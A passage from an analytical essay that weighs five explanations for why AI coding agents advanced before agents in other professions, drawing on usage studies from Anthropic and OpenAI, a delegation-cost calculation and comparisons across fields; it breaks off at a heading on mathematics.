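Material from other professions is also harder to obtain. Open-source licences allow people to copy and change code, although some attach conditions, and MiniMax collected pull requests only from repositories with permissive licences. Lawyers' files, patients' records and banks' client data contain other people's confidential information, so the professionals who hold them cannot simply publish or sell them. Microsoft's products hold a great deal of office work, but even Microsoft did not use private customer data in the first phase of training unless users had opted in or an agreement covered it.

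AI companies can buy some of the material they lack. Microsoft AI obtained books and journals through agreements with publishers, and a company could license legal or medical textbooks in the same way. Textbooks explain how to do the work, but the actual cases are in confidential files. Many companies also keep their code private, but software had an advantage because a large amount of other code was public, and programmers used the same languages and tools for both.

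### Invented tasks and paid experts

Developers can now create some exercises instead of finding them all in public records. When a project ran properly but its pull request made a poor exercise, Microsoft AI had a model create a new problem in the same project and write tests for it. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, describes more than 10,000 exercises from real issues and a separate system that invents command-line tasks.

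Microsoft AI has also generated simulated office tasks. Models start from a short description of a workplace, such as a travel agency or a warehouse, then write the software tools, fill a database with made-up records and invent user requests. The system carries out the planned actions to check that each task works. It has produced more than 150 such environments and 130,000 tasks.

That is about half the number of coding exercises, but the tasks are far less varied, because each invented environment supplies up to 870 of them on average, whereas each repository supplied about three. The grading is also less certain, because an AI judge does part of it. A model can only invent environments that draw on subjects in its training data. It can make up a plausible warehouse from text about stock control, but not the unwritten way a particular hospital handles two conflicting guidelines.

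Professionals can supply such knowledge directly, and AI companies pay them to write training tasks. A lawyer could invent a dispute over a lease, write the letters and contracts, and list the points that a good answer must cover. Answers could then be graded against the list without exposing a client's secrets. But every new task takes a professional's time, whereas Microsoft AI built its exercises from material that open-source programmers had already written for their own reasons.

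These substitutes became practical only after models had learned to program. Agents built the containers for Microsoft AI's coding exercises, and models wrote the software for Microsoft AI's imaginary offices. In 2021, a profession without a suitable public record of its work had no comparable way to create one. Today a few experts can describe their work and have agents build much of the practice environment, but they still have to decide what counts as a good result.

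## Developers as early adopters

Tests, sandboxes and public code help explain why agents became good at software, but they explain less well why programmers were already heavy users of chat assistants. Another explanation is that programmers tend to try new tools soon after release, can adapt them to their own work, and can usually tolerate an agent's mistakes.

### Amodei's argument

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this explanation in a 2025 interview on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. When Collison asked where Anthropic's revenue came from, Amodei said that coding had grown fastest, and that the biggest cause was the way new technology spreads through society. He said every field had a "huge overhang", meaning that models could already do far more than people were using them for. He thought a single bank or insurer could gain enormously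 from existing models, even if the models stopped improving and nobody built new products on them.

Amodei attributed the delay to how large organisations work. The chief executives he talked to often understood what AI could do, but a company of 10,000 or 100,000 people takes time to change how it operates. Programmers, by contrast, are used to new technology and are "socially and technically adjacent" to the people who develop AI models. Two hours after Anthropic released Claude Code, he said, someone had tried 10,000 things with it and plugged it into all the frameworks. A drug company or a traditional retailer does not move that fast. He therefore expected other fields to grow as coding had, but more slowly.

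Social and technical closeness are different advantages. A programmer who follows AI researchers online hears about a new agent on the day it comes out. Because she knows how to use a command line, she can install it that evening and connect it to her repository. A lawyer who shares an office building with AI researchers would hear the same news but might not know how to use the agent.

Amodei's claim is narrower than it first sounds because it sets aside two of the most obvious rival explanations. He offered it as the main cause of growth in use "other than that we focused on coding and the models are good at coding". He also has a commercial interest in the claim, since a company that sells AI to banks benefits if banks believe that only their own habits are holding them back. If he is right, two groups with access to the same model should use it very differently depending on how close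 they are to the people who build it, and even lawyers should take up agents quickly if they work at an AI company.

There is some evidence of an overhang even within software, with models capable of more autonomy than people gave them. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth, with no jump at each new model release, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users seem to have been learning to trust the agent with more, or trying bigger jobs. The figure fell somewhat after mid-January, possibly because the number of users doubled within weeks and newcomers were more cautious. This evidence does not show that use lags further behind ability in a bank than in a software company.

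### Mistakes that are cheap to undo

People are more willing to try a new tool if its mistakes do little harm. A programmer can reject an agent's change before release or undo it afterwards. In most countries anyone may write and sell ordinary software without a licence, whereas lawyers and doctors answer to professional bodies that can end their careers. A lawyer may have an agent draft a contract, but she remains responsible for every clause, so she has a strong reason to read them all.

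Programmers could begin using AI agents on work where little was at stake, such as internal tools and prototypes, and there is a great deal of such work. The stakes are much higher for some other software, since nobody can take back leaked customer data, and faulty code in an aircraft or a medical device can kill people.

Anthropic's February study measured how programmers' trust in an agent changes with experience. Users can switch off Claude Code's default requests for approval and let it act automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from a user's instruction until the agent stops. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners approve each step in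 advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which users can do only if they understand what the agent is working on.

The rise in auto-approval may exaggerate how much trust grows. Some users may have wanted auto-approval from the start but taken a while to change the default. The study also covered only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before it was published in February had averaged nearly five a day. Those users are enthusiasts, and people who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before that point.

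In the study's sample of tool calls from many companies' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

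The risk of an irreversible action is higher over a whole task than the 0.8% for a single call. If an agent made 50 calls, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action would be 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%. In practice such actions are probably concentrated in certain jobs, so most tasks would contain none and a few would contain many. The low figure also reflects what people delegate. If a company lets an agent draft refunds but has an employee send them, those refunds don't count as irreversible agent actions, even though they are hard to recover. And because the figure covers all fields together, it isn't evidence that software is safer than the rest.

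Anthropic is more cautious than Amodei and treats it as an open question whether adoption in other fields will follow the same pattern as in software. People can test code, but an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort to check. Where checking the work requires the same expertise as producing it, people may hand over control more slowly or in a different way.

### When delegation pays

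The cost of checking can decide whether an agent is worth using at all. Suppose a task would take a person four hours, and an agent succeeds at it 70% of the time. The person checks the agent's result and, if it is wrong, does the whole task herself. On average, delegation costs her:

checking time + chance of failure × time to do the task herself

If checking takes half an hour, she can expect to spend 0.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.7 hours, less than half the four hours the task would take her. If the same agent's work takes three hours to check, she can expect to spend 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.2 hours, so doing the task herself would be faster. The break-even point is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 hours of checking. More generally, delegation saves time when the checking time, as a fraction of the time the task would take her, is smaller than the agent's chance of success.

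Programmers could benefit from agents that failed often partly because, with good tests, they could check much of the work in minutes. A lawyer who receives a four-hour research memo from the same agent may have to open every case it cites, confirm that each one supports the argument, and look for important cases it left out.

The formula leaves out the time needed to write instructions, and it treats a failed attempt as worthless, although a person can often repair one. It also assumes that she notices every failure. Suppose the half-hour check misses one failure in ten. Then 3% of all results go out wrong, and she redoes the task in the 27% of cases where she catches the failure. She spends an average of 0.5 + 0.27 × 4 = 1.58 hours per task, not counting the consequences of the failures she missed.

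In software, she might need five hours to find the fault later, undo the change and do the work properly. That adds 0.03 × 5 = 0.15 hours on average, for a total of 1.73, so delegating is still much faster than doing the task herself. But if the mistake is a missed deadline in a lawsuit, and sorting out the consequences takes 100 hours, that adds 3 hours on average, for a total of 4.58. Delegating then takes longer than doing the task herself, even though the check is just as quick. A full comparison would also count the mistakes she would make herself, which would favour delegating somewhat.

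Delegating work to an agent can still be worthwhile when checking the result takes days. In the same Cheeky Pint interview, Amodei described work with the drug company Novo Nordisk on clinical study reports, which set out the results of drug trials. A report normally takes about nine weeks to write. Claude produced one in five minutes, and a person then spent a few days checking it. If nine weeks means 45 days of one person's work and the check takes three, delegation saves time as long as the agent succeeds more than once in 15 attempts. The saving is smaller if some of the nine weeks is spent waiting for colleagues. Even so, delegation looks worthwhile in this heavily regulated field with no automatic test, because writing the report takes so much longer than checking it. A company that knows about such a saving and doesn't act on it would be a good example of Amodei's overhang.

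Quick checks also add up. A programmer who needs half an hour per result can check 80 in a 40-hour week, while a lawyer who needs three hours can check 13. Anthropic's staff have already run into this limit. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds from the same study, in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Employees responded by building tools to monitor their agents, and the share of sessions spent managing agents this way rose from 10% to 22%.

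### Whether people really check

A review can also be quick because the person barely checks the agent's work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. This kind of work involves decisions with more than one reasonable answer, such as what to measure or how to interpret ambiguous evidence. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. On a choice between two options, they would have chosen it only about half the time if the agent's preference had made no difference.

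The trial suggests that when no test or similar check can settle a question, people who believe they are making the decision may be following the agent. It does not show that experts would accept an outright error, because the options were meant to be defensible. In the shop example, a test can catch the wrong delivery charge, but if an agent recommends leaving gift cards out of the 50 euros, people might simply accept the recommendation.

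Heavy delegation may also weaken the knowledge developers need to check the work. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a trial with 52 developers in which those who had AI help scored lower on comprehension, except when they used it to get explanations instead of handing over the work. The trial was small and measured understanding, not the quality of code review. Still, programmers who delegate while learning may end up with code they can't judge well.

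Early adoption is weak evidence that programmers supervise agents well, because they may instead be relying on tests, colleagues and the ability to undo changes. People in professions without those protections could not safely adopt agents in the same way.

### The same tool inside and outside OpenAI

The best evidence on Amodei's prediction comes from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's Codex. The authors are OpenAI employees, except for two academics who worked for it as paid contractors. They compared people with personal accounts, people with accounts through a client organisation, and OpenAI employees. Automated classifiers sorted the requests so the researchers did not have to read anyone's messages.

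The main measure is Codex's share of a user's output tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates. If a user's ChatGPT conversations produced 800 tokens in the previous 28 days and her Codex sessions produced 200, her Codex share is 20%. The table shows how the groups differed in June 2026. A "skill" is a set of instructions for a recurring job, which a user can write herself or get from someone else.

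| | Personal accounts | Client organisations | OpenAI employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who used a skill that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

Johnston and colleagues point out that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, people should use it in similar ways wherever it is available. The large differences in use suggest that other things matter, such as access to the right files, managers' expectations and a way to review the results.

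The researchers also compared professions at client firms with good records, inferring each person's role from their job title. The average engineer generated 26.8% of their tokens with Codex, compared with 1.9% for the average person in a legal role. Yet Codex produced 17.6% of all tokens generated by legal users. The two legal figures differ because a few heavy users generated a disproportionate share of the tokens. For example, if 98 of 100 lawyers used only ChatGPT, while the other two used only Codex and generated ten times as much text each, the average lawyer's Codex share would be 2%, but Codex would account for 20 of every 118 units of text, or about 17%.

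By January 2026, engineers at OpenAI had already moved more than half of their AI use to Codex, while the share in departments such as legal and recruiting was close to zero. The share in those departments rose gradually to about 20% by early April, then to about 75% within a month. By June, Codex's share exceeded 90% in almost every department. That month, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens across Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025.

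This partly fits Amodei's argument. Legal work was no easier to test in May than in January, and lawyers still needed licences, so neither the difficulty of testing nor the licensing requirement can have been an absolute barrier to using an agent. But the timing also counts against the simplest version of his argument, in which being socially close to AI developers is enough for people to adopt agents. OpenAI's lawyers worked alongside the people who built Codex throughout 2025 and still hardly used it at the start of 2026.

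Several other things could explain the rise. As part of a company-wide push to adopt Codex, OpenAI ran training sessions and regularly gathered feedback. Employees shared tips and skills, and could use Codex without limits. The tool also became easier to use for people outside engineering. Codex at first worked only through a command line, but during the study period OpenAI launched desktop apps for Mac and Windows and an update for knowledge work. The models improved too. Because these changes overlapped and OpenAI had no comparison group, the study cannot separate their effects. OpenAI could learn more by offering the same training to the legal departments of some randomly chosen client firms and comparing them with those of the other firms.

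OpenAI's lawyers also had an advantage that most lawyers lack, because a confidential contract they give Codex stays within the company that employs them. A law firm that uses Codex this way is sending a client's confidential information to an outside supplier, and may first need the client's consent and a security review, however well its lawyers are trained.

Slow-moving organisations alone do not easily explain the gap at client firms. Engineers and lawyers there largely share the same top management and general resistance to change, yet the average engineer's Codex share was 14 times the average lawyer's. Programmers probably adopt tools faster as a profession, and Codex probably also suited their work better, since OpenAI designed it for software. The count also excludes other companies' agents, and some of these lawyers may have been using one made for law.

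A high share of tokens also does not mean that agents had taken over legal judgement. An agent generates more text than a chat because it reads files, runs commands and corrects itself, so its share of tokens can rise faster than the amount of useful work. Common uses of Codex among both technical and non-technical staff at OpenAI included producing documents, collaborating with colleagues and managing applications. A lawyer could use Codex for much of this and still write all her advice herself.

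Johnston and colleagues suggest that software came first because the work is digital, divides into separate pieces and gives results that people can verify, and not only because of programmers' habits. The number of weekly Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and it grew fastest among people who were not developers, though from a much smaller base. In December 2025, 2.1% of sampled personal users made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more, by a model's estimate. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%. Both figures include requests that the agent may not have completed.

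### What surveys and interviews add

Usage records show what people do with an agent but not why. Surveys can partly explain why, although many are answered by managers instead of the people who do the work. Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025) introduces a survey of more than 500 technical leaders, run with the research firm Material. According to Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 86% of the organisations used coding agents for production code, the code that runs in live products. 57% used agents of any kind for work with several stages, but only 16% used them for processes that crossed several teams.

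These figures suggest that nearly every organisation had allowed coding agents, but a company where one team uses an agent counts as much as one where everybody does. Six months after the survey came out, only 17.3% of active users at client organisations in the Codex study had used Codex in the previous 28 days. The samples and products differ, but the contrast shows why it is a mistake to infer that most employees use agents because most companies do. Technical leaders may also be more enthusiastic than their staff, and the survey's sponsor sells agents.

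A manager's answer also can't show whether developers trust the tools they use. Developers' behaviour is better evidence, and it suggests considerable distrust. Even after hundreds of sessions, Claude Code users left full auto-approval off more often than not, and they interrupted the agent more than beginners did. But a programmer who expects an agent to fail three times in ten can still use it all day if she can catch most failures with little effort, as in the example of the four-hour task. A doctor who expected the same failure rate but couldn't catch failures as easily might sensibly refuse to use it.

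Interviews give a better idea of what slows adoption elsewhere. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that they held 66 interviews and that the companies, all in the United States, included law firms, hedge funds, trucking companies, publishers and manufacturers. The researchers chose the companies for variety, so the results do not show how common their experiences are in the wider economy. Because all the companies were already customers, the interviews also offer little evidence about firms that tried AI and gave up.

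Much of what the interviewees described fits Amodei's picture of organisations that struggle to change. When managers imposed automation, employees could come to fear surveillance or losing their jobs, and experts sometimes resisted even though the new workflow depended on their knowledge. The most valuable uses often required a company to reorganise roles (for instance, by having one person handle a process from start to finish), which takes far longer than installing a tool.

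But inertia explains only part of the delay. Some tasks did not get faster with AI, and an expert who declines to use it for those is making a sound decision. Enthusiasm also caused problems. At one company, keen users flooded the IT team with AI-generated instructions, including a set that ran to seven pages. The employee who sent that set saved herself some writing, but a colleague then had a lot to read. Such a request looks like successful adoption in the usage data.

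Faisal also reports, based on the interviews, that staff in sales, operations and finance were using coding agents to build tools that would once have needed a developer. Of the about 100 pieces of AI-built software that the researchers could categorise, 80% automated something people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets or chasing documents. If a salesperson has an agent write a program to update her spreadsheet, a classifier may label the request as software development, although its purpose is sales. Part of software's apparent lead may therefore be office work from other fields that was done with code.

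Other professions can gain some of the programmers' advantage. OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams did not have to become engineers to use agents, and other companies can also pay for generous use, train their staff and seat a few engineers beside them. Confidentiality and professional liability are harder to change. A lawyer can learn to use an agent in an afternoon, but she still needs a way to check its work that is quick enough to make delegation worthwhile and reliable enough for her to sign the result.

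## AI companies' own need for engineers

The last of the five explanations is that AI companies had their own reasons to start with code when they chose which skills to train and which products to build. Good engineers are scarce and expensive. AI research involves a lot of programming, so a coding agent might speed it up. Developers would pay for coding tools, and the companies' own staff could try them and quickly tell whether they were any good. OpenAI, for example, built Codex for programmers, and its lawyers started using it only later.

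These motives would later lead to different choices. A company that mainly wants revenue should move into law or finance as soon as its models can do useful work there, but one that mainly wants faster research has much less reason to.

### How Claude Code began

Anthropic's best-known agent started as a tool for its own employees. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic already had models that were good at coding, and that around the beginning of 2025 he concluded they could noticeably speed up an AI company's own research. To do that, the models needed a harness, the software that lets a model open files and run commands. He encouraged employees to experiment but didn't require it. The tool they built, which he thinks was originally called Claude CLI, spread quickly. Anthropic released it because Amodei reasoned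 that the hundreds of people using it there were a fair sample of programmers elsewhere.

Boris Cherny, who wrote the tool, recalls less planning. According to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), it was his side project in an experimental division, and Amodei was so surprised by its popularity that he asked whether Cherny was forcing engineers to use it. Stellar Moments' *Inside Claude Code* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview with Cherny, adds that he only wanted to understand Anthropic's API and wrote a small chat program to test it. The tool had probably begun to spread before Amodei encouraged it, because Bloomberg describes months of enthusiasm inside the company, and the push he remembers came only weeks before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025.

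In both accounts, a programmer built something he could use, and the programmers around him wanted it too. Neither describes an executive comparing coding with law or medicine and choosing coding. The summary of Cherny's interview does mention a broader strategy, in which Anthropic would teach models to write code, then use tools, then use computers. But Amodei told Patel that although AI had improved about as fast as he expected, he might not have predicted "the specific direction of code".

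Amodei says daily use by Anthropic's own programmers gave the company fast feedback, which mattered most before Claude Code had millions of outside users. He says this is why Anthropic launched a coding product rather than a pharmaceutical company, even though his background is in biology. When an agent gets the shop's delivery rule wrong, a programmer at Anthropic can notice the mistake that afternoon and tell a colleague who works on the tool, but the company has no laboratory to test whether a drug proposed by the agent works.

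The Claude Code team still works this way. Willison (2026) reports in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that an agent the team can call on in Slack, a workplace chat program, now lands 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests.

### The goal of automating AI research

OpenAI has been the most explicit about wanting agents for its own research. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines of September 2026 for an automated research intern and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The intern would carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher would also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research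 Intern*, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI had refocused all its research on this project by spring 2026.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal, according to its own measurements. Until June, its agents' total running time was less than the working time of its research staff. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. eWeek notes that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Experiments per researcher also reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI had far more computing power by then, which makes experiments easier to run.

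Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours. This evidence is all the more persuasive because nobody had set it as a target. However, high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what agents wrote.

To test a new training method, an AI researcher has to write the code for it, build a way to measure the result, run the experiment on many computers and find the bugs. A company that wants to automate AI research therefore has to automate much of software engineering, but not a field like tax law.

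A better coding model may also help its developer build the next model sooner, creating a feedback loop. Amodei estimated in February 2026 that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15% to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. Patel objected that the company with the best coding model should then pull ahead, yet the leading companies keep overtaking one another. Amodei replied that a 5% gain had been too small to notice, and that some competitors use Anthropic's models too. Patel's objection is a good reason to doubt that the loop is strong, but a company can still invest in coding because it expects such a loop.

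Altman's deadlines date from October 2025, when Codex and Claude Code were already on sale. They help explain why OpenAI kept investing in coding agents but are weaker evidence about why it started.

### Expensive staff and paying customers

OpenAI's spending on agents gives some idea of how much it values its researchers' time. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. Over a year of 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but it could otherwise sell that computing power or use it for training.

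Noam Brown of OpenAI told The Information that for most tasks he would choose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 over a human research intern. He said this at a conference where young AI researchers were queuing to meet OpenAI's recruiters. So far, AI companies seem to want more work from scarce people rather than a smaller payroll. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that Anthropic tripled in size in a year and hires more technical staff than before, although fewer of them are beginners.

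Revenue is harder to separate from the other motives because it is partly a result of success. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He did not say how much came from coding, but said large companies were adopting Claude Code faster than they had adopted Anthropic's ordinary API, sometimes taking shortcuts through their own purchasing rules. Income on that scale gives a company a strong reason to keep improving its coding agent, but it can't explain why Cherny wrote the first version.

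The wish for revenue does not fully explain why Anthropic began with software. Amodei said that a model's advice to move one part of a molecule could be worth tens of millions of dollars to a drug company, while telling someone to restart a computer might be worth a few cents. For revenue alone, drug discovery would have been an attractive place to begin, but Anthropic chose software, where it could also build the product and judge it.

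### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

If coding agents meet AI companies' own needs, the benefit should be visible inside those companies. In October 2026, Wilmers and colleagues published the most detailed attempt to measure that benefit, using Anthropic's employment records, usage logs, surveys and 17 interviews. Their best-known result is that there were six agent hours for each employee hour in August.

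The ratio depends on how the hours were counted. According to Park's (2026) Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, the agent total covers all agents in sessions that employees had started, including helper agents working in parallel, but leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes. The human total is the number of employees multiplied by 40 hours a week. If employees actually worked 60 hours, the ratio would be four to one. The ratio in the research organisation was 19 to one, which fits the idea that AI companies want agents above all for research.

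Engineers also made 5.1 times as many commits each as in December 2025. To find out how much of such growth came from agents, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The design resembles the one Chen and Stratton used for firms. An engineer counted as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. Adopters went on to add much more code.

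Part of that increase may come from timing. An engineer who starts using agents in the month a big new project begins would have written more code that month anyway. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that adoption was not random.

To check whether the additional code was worse, researchers compared each engineer's agent-written code with code the same engineer wrote by hand in the same month and folder. Colleagues deleted or reversed both kinds equally often. The comparison was careful, but engineers may have given the agents the easier changes, and it would miss faults that took more than a few months to surface.

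Anthropic has produced several other estimates of how much AI helps its staff, and they differ widely. It surveyed 132 employees in August 2025. The State of AI describes a later company report that included a poll of 130 research staff, who compared working with Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, to working without AI.

| Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' own estimate of productivity | August 2025 | 50% higher |
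| Amodei's estimate of the overall speed-up | February 2026 | 15–20% |
| Research staff's estimate of their output | from April 2026 | about 4 times as much |
| Code merged per engineer per day | second quarter of 2026, compared with 2024 | 8 times as much |
| Commits per engineer | 2026, compared with December 2025 | 5.1 times as many |

The figures differ partly because the models improved over the year and partly because each figure covers a different share of the work. If agents make a fifth of a company's work four times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, engineers could accurately report a fourfold gain on the tasks they delegate. The company's work as a whole would still take 0.8 + 0.2/4 = 0.85 of the original time, a speed-up of about 18%. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure for code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

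*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) cites an estimate that reading everything an engineer's or researcher's agents write in one week would take 424 hours, more than two and a half times the hours in a week. For legal and policy staff, the figure is 26 hours. Much of an agent's output is intermediate work that nobody needs to read, and engineers can check some of the rest with tests. Hochstein also notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

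Anthropic published totals and charts but not the underlying data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. It also sells the product it studied. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) said of an earlier study that the company has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the October study, shortly before a possible stock market listing. These interests give more reason to doubt the headline ratio than the comparison of adopters with non-adopters, which had a stated method and could have shown no effect.

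Even if every figure is right, the study shows only that an AI company had a strong reason to want good coding agents in 2026. Finding out whether that reason made coding agents good in the first place would require evidence about earlier training decisions.

### Karpathy's chess example

In 2025, Karpathy argued that AI advances fastest on work a program can verify. In 2026, he added that a model's ability at a task also depends on whether laboratories emphasised it in training, according to MarketNews's summary of an interview with him. The summary gives a rough formula for ability as the product of verifiability, training attention, the amount of data and economic value. These factors have no units, so the formula means only that a model will be weak at a task if any one of them is close to zero.

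Willison (2024) gives the example of chess. GPT-4 played better than earlier models, which may be due to its training data rather than greater general intelligence. He quotes an OpenAI paper saying that the data included chess games, and only those between players rated 1800 or higher, roughly strong club players. He adds that no other company's models had yet shown any talent for chess.

Chess is a useful comparison because it has most of software's other advantages. A program can check every move and determine who won, the board resets instantly, and huge numbers of games are public. Yet some large language models still played badly in 2024, apparently because their developers had not made the effort to improve their chess. The example is not conclusive, since chess games are common on the web and other companies' training data probably contained some. OpenAI's selection of good games may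 have made the difference, or something else about its models may have.

Chess also shows why a company might ignore a task that is easy to train a model to do. Ordinary chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, so few customers would pay for a language model that plays well, and such a model would not help an AI company with its own work.

### Did companies choose code because it was easy to train?

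However, AI companies may have chosen coding because tests, sandboxes and public code made it promising. Their choice would then be part of how the other causes took effect rather than a separate cause.

Amodei's account of training supports this objection. He told Patel that reinforcement learning started with simple tasks such as mathematics competitions, moved on to broader ones such as code, and is now spreading to many others. AI companies don't need the answers to competition problems and can hardly sell them, but they train models on these problems because a program can grade the answers. He also said that Anthropic's models were already good at coding when he called for a tool to speed up research, so the decision to build Claude Code cannot have created that skill.

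Companies can also widen the gap between fields by training models more in the fields where training is easier. Suppose contract law is half as verifiable as software, and a company therefore gives it half as much training. If MarketNews's formula is roughly right and everything else is equal, the model will be a quarter as capable in contract law as in software, because the formula multiplies verifiability by training. With equal training, it would be half as capable. If a company always trains what is easiest, the gap will therefore look more natural than it is.

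The leading American developers publish little about how they divide their training among fields, though Microsoft AI is a partial exception. Its coding exercises outnumbered its simulated office tasks by about two to one, although few of the world's workers are programmers. The motive is unclear, because public pull requests also gave the company a ready supply of coding exercises.

Benchmarks favour software and other work that is easy to grade, which gives AI companies another reason to focus on code. A company that only wanted to top the published rankings would have trained its models heavily on code even if it employed no engineers who needed help.

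An experiment could test whether software's lead came from ease of training or from the companies' choices. A developer could train one general model for software, accounting and contract law, spending the same amount of computing power and expert time on each, and have professionals in each field grade the results without knowing which model produced them. If the model improved far more in software, ease of training would be the better explanation. If it improved about equally in all three, much of software's lead would come from the companies' choices. Internal budgets would also help, especially any that show how much a company spent on each field before it knew which would improve fastest.

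Without such evidence, the most plausible account is that AI companies chose code from among the fields that were easy to train for because they needed it themselves. Mathematics, chess and programming were all easy to grade, but programming was the only one that the companies also did all day and could sell to millions of people.

### Which fields the companies turn to next

AI companies also employ people outside engineering. Wilmers and colleagues also tracked contracts processed by Anthropic's lawyers, deals closed by its sales staff, invoices handled by its accounts department and people hired by its recruiters. All these employees can try an agent on their own work and tell a colleague what went wrong, as OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff could once they took up Codex. This gives law, sales, finance and recruitment some of the advantage that programming had, but only for work that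 AI companies need, which includes reviewing many commercial contracts but not defending people accused of crimes.

Customers have also used coding agents in other fields. Fortune (2026) reported in January that people who had never written code were using Claude Code to book theatre tickets and file taxes. Anthropic released Cowork for such users the same month. Their use of Claude Code, which was not meant for them, had made it easier to see what they wanted.

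The companies are also training models for more kinds of work. In February, Amodei said that models' limited ability to operate a computer through its screen was one of the things holding back wider use. He wants training tasks to be varied enough that skills carry over to programs and jobs the model has never practised, so Anthropic does not try to train on every one.

A company that has no experts of its own can buy their help. Patel mentioned firms that seem to exist to teach models how to use particular office programs, and one of his sponsors, Labelbox, advertises training tasks written by specialists in many subjects. Hired experts can write tasks and grade answers, but they are less likely to notice the small annoyances of depending on a tool every day. Anthropic's programmers could report those annoyances as soon as they encountered them.

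How much this matters depends on whether skills carry over from one field to another, as Amodei hopes. If they do, a field can benefit from training not designed for it. If each field needs its own tasks and experts, companies will probably pay first for training in large markets such as law, finance and medicine. It could then be a long time before they train agents for a small profession such as land surveying, even if its work is easy to check, because few people at an AI company know anything about it and there are few surveyors to sell to.

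## Which explanation fits other kinds of work

Software engineering has all five advantages, so its history cannot show which of them mattered most. Other fields have only some of them. The table rates six fields, but only roughly, because each includes different kinds of work. "Open-ended AI research" means work on a question that has no known answer and no agreed way to judge whether an answer is good.

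| Field | Automatic check | Resettable environment | Public record of the work | Early adopters | AI companies' need or effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Good for small changes | Yes | Very large | Many | Strong need, much effort |
| Mathematics | Complete for formal proofs, partial otherwise | Yes | Large, but mostly finished proofs | Few people in total | Little need, much effort |
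| Hardware design | Good | Yes | Small | Some | Some need, effort unclear |
| Routine office tasks | Only where someone builds one | Only in simulation | Small | Fewer | Some need, growing effort |
| Open-ended AI research | None | Mostly | Large, but mostly finished papers | Many | Very strong need |
| Robots | Slow and unreliable | Only in simulation | Small | Few | Little need |

If automatic checks were the main reason for software's lead, agents should also be strong in mathematics and hardware design, and weak in open-ended research. The environment explanation makes similar predictions, except that agents should do better at research, because most of it is done on a computer. If public code mattered most, agents should lag in hardware design despite its good checks. The early adoption explanation predicts only where people use agents, not what agents can do. If AI companies' own needs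 mattered most, open-ended AI research should be one of the first things agents master, because few skills would be worth more to those companies.

### Mathematics

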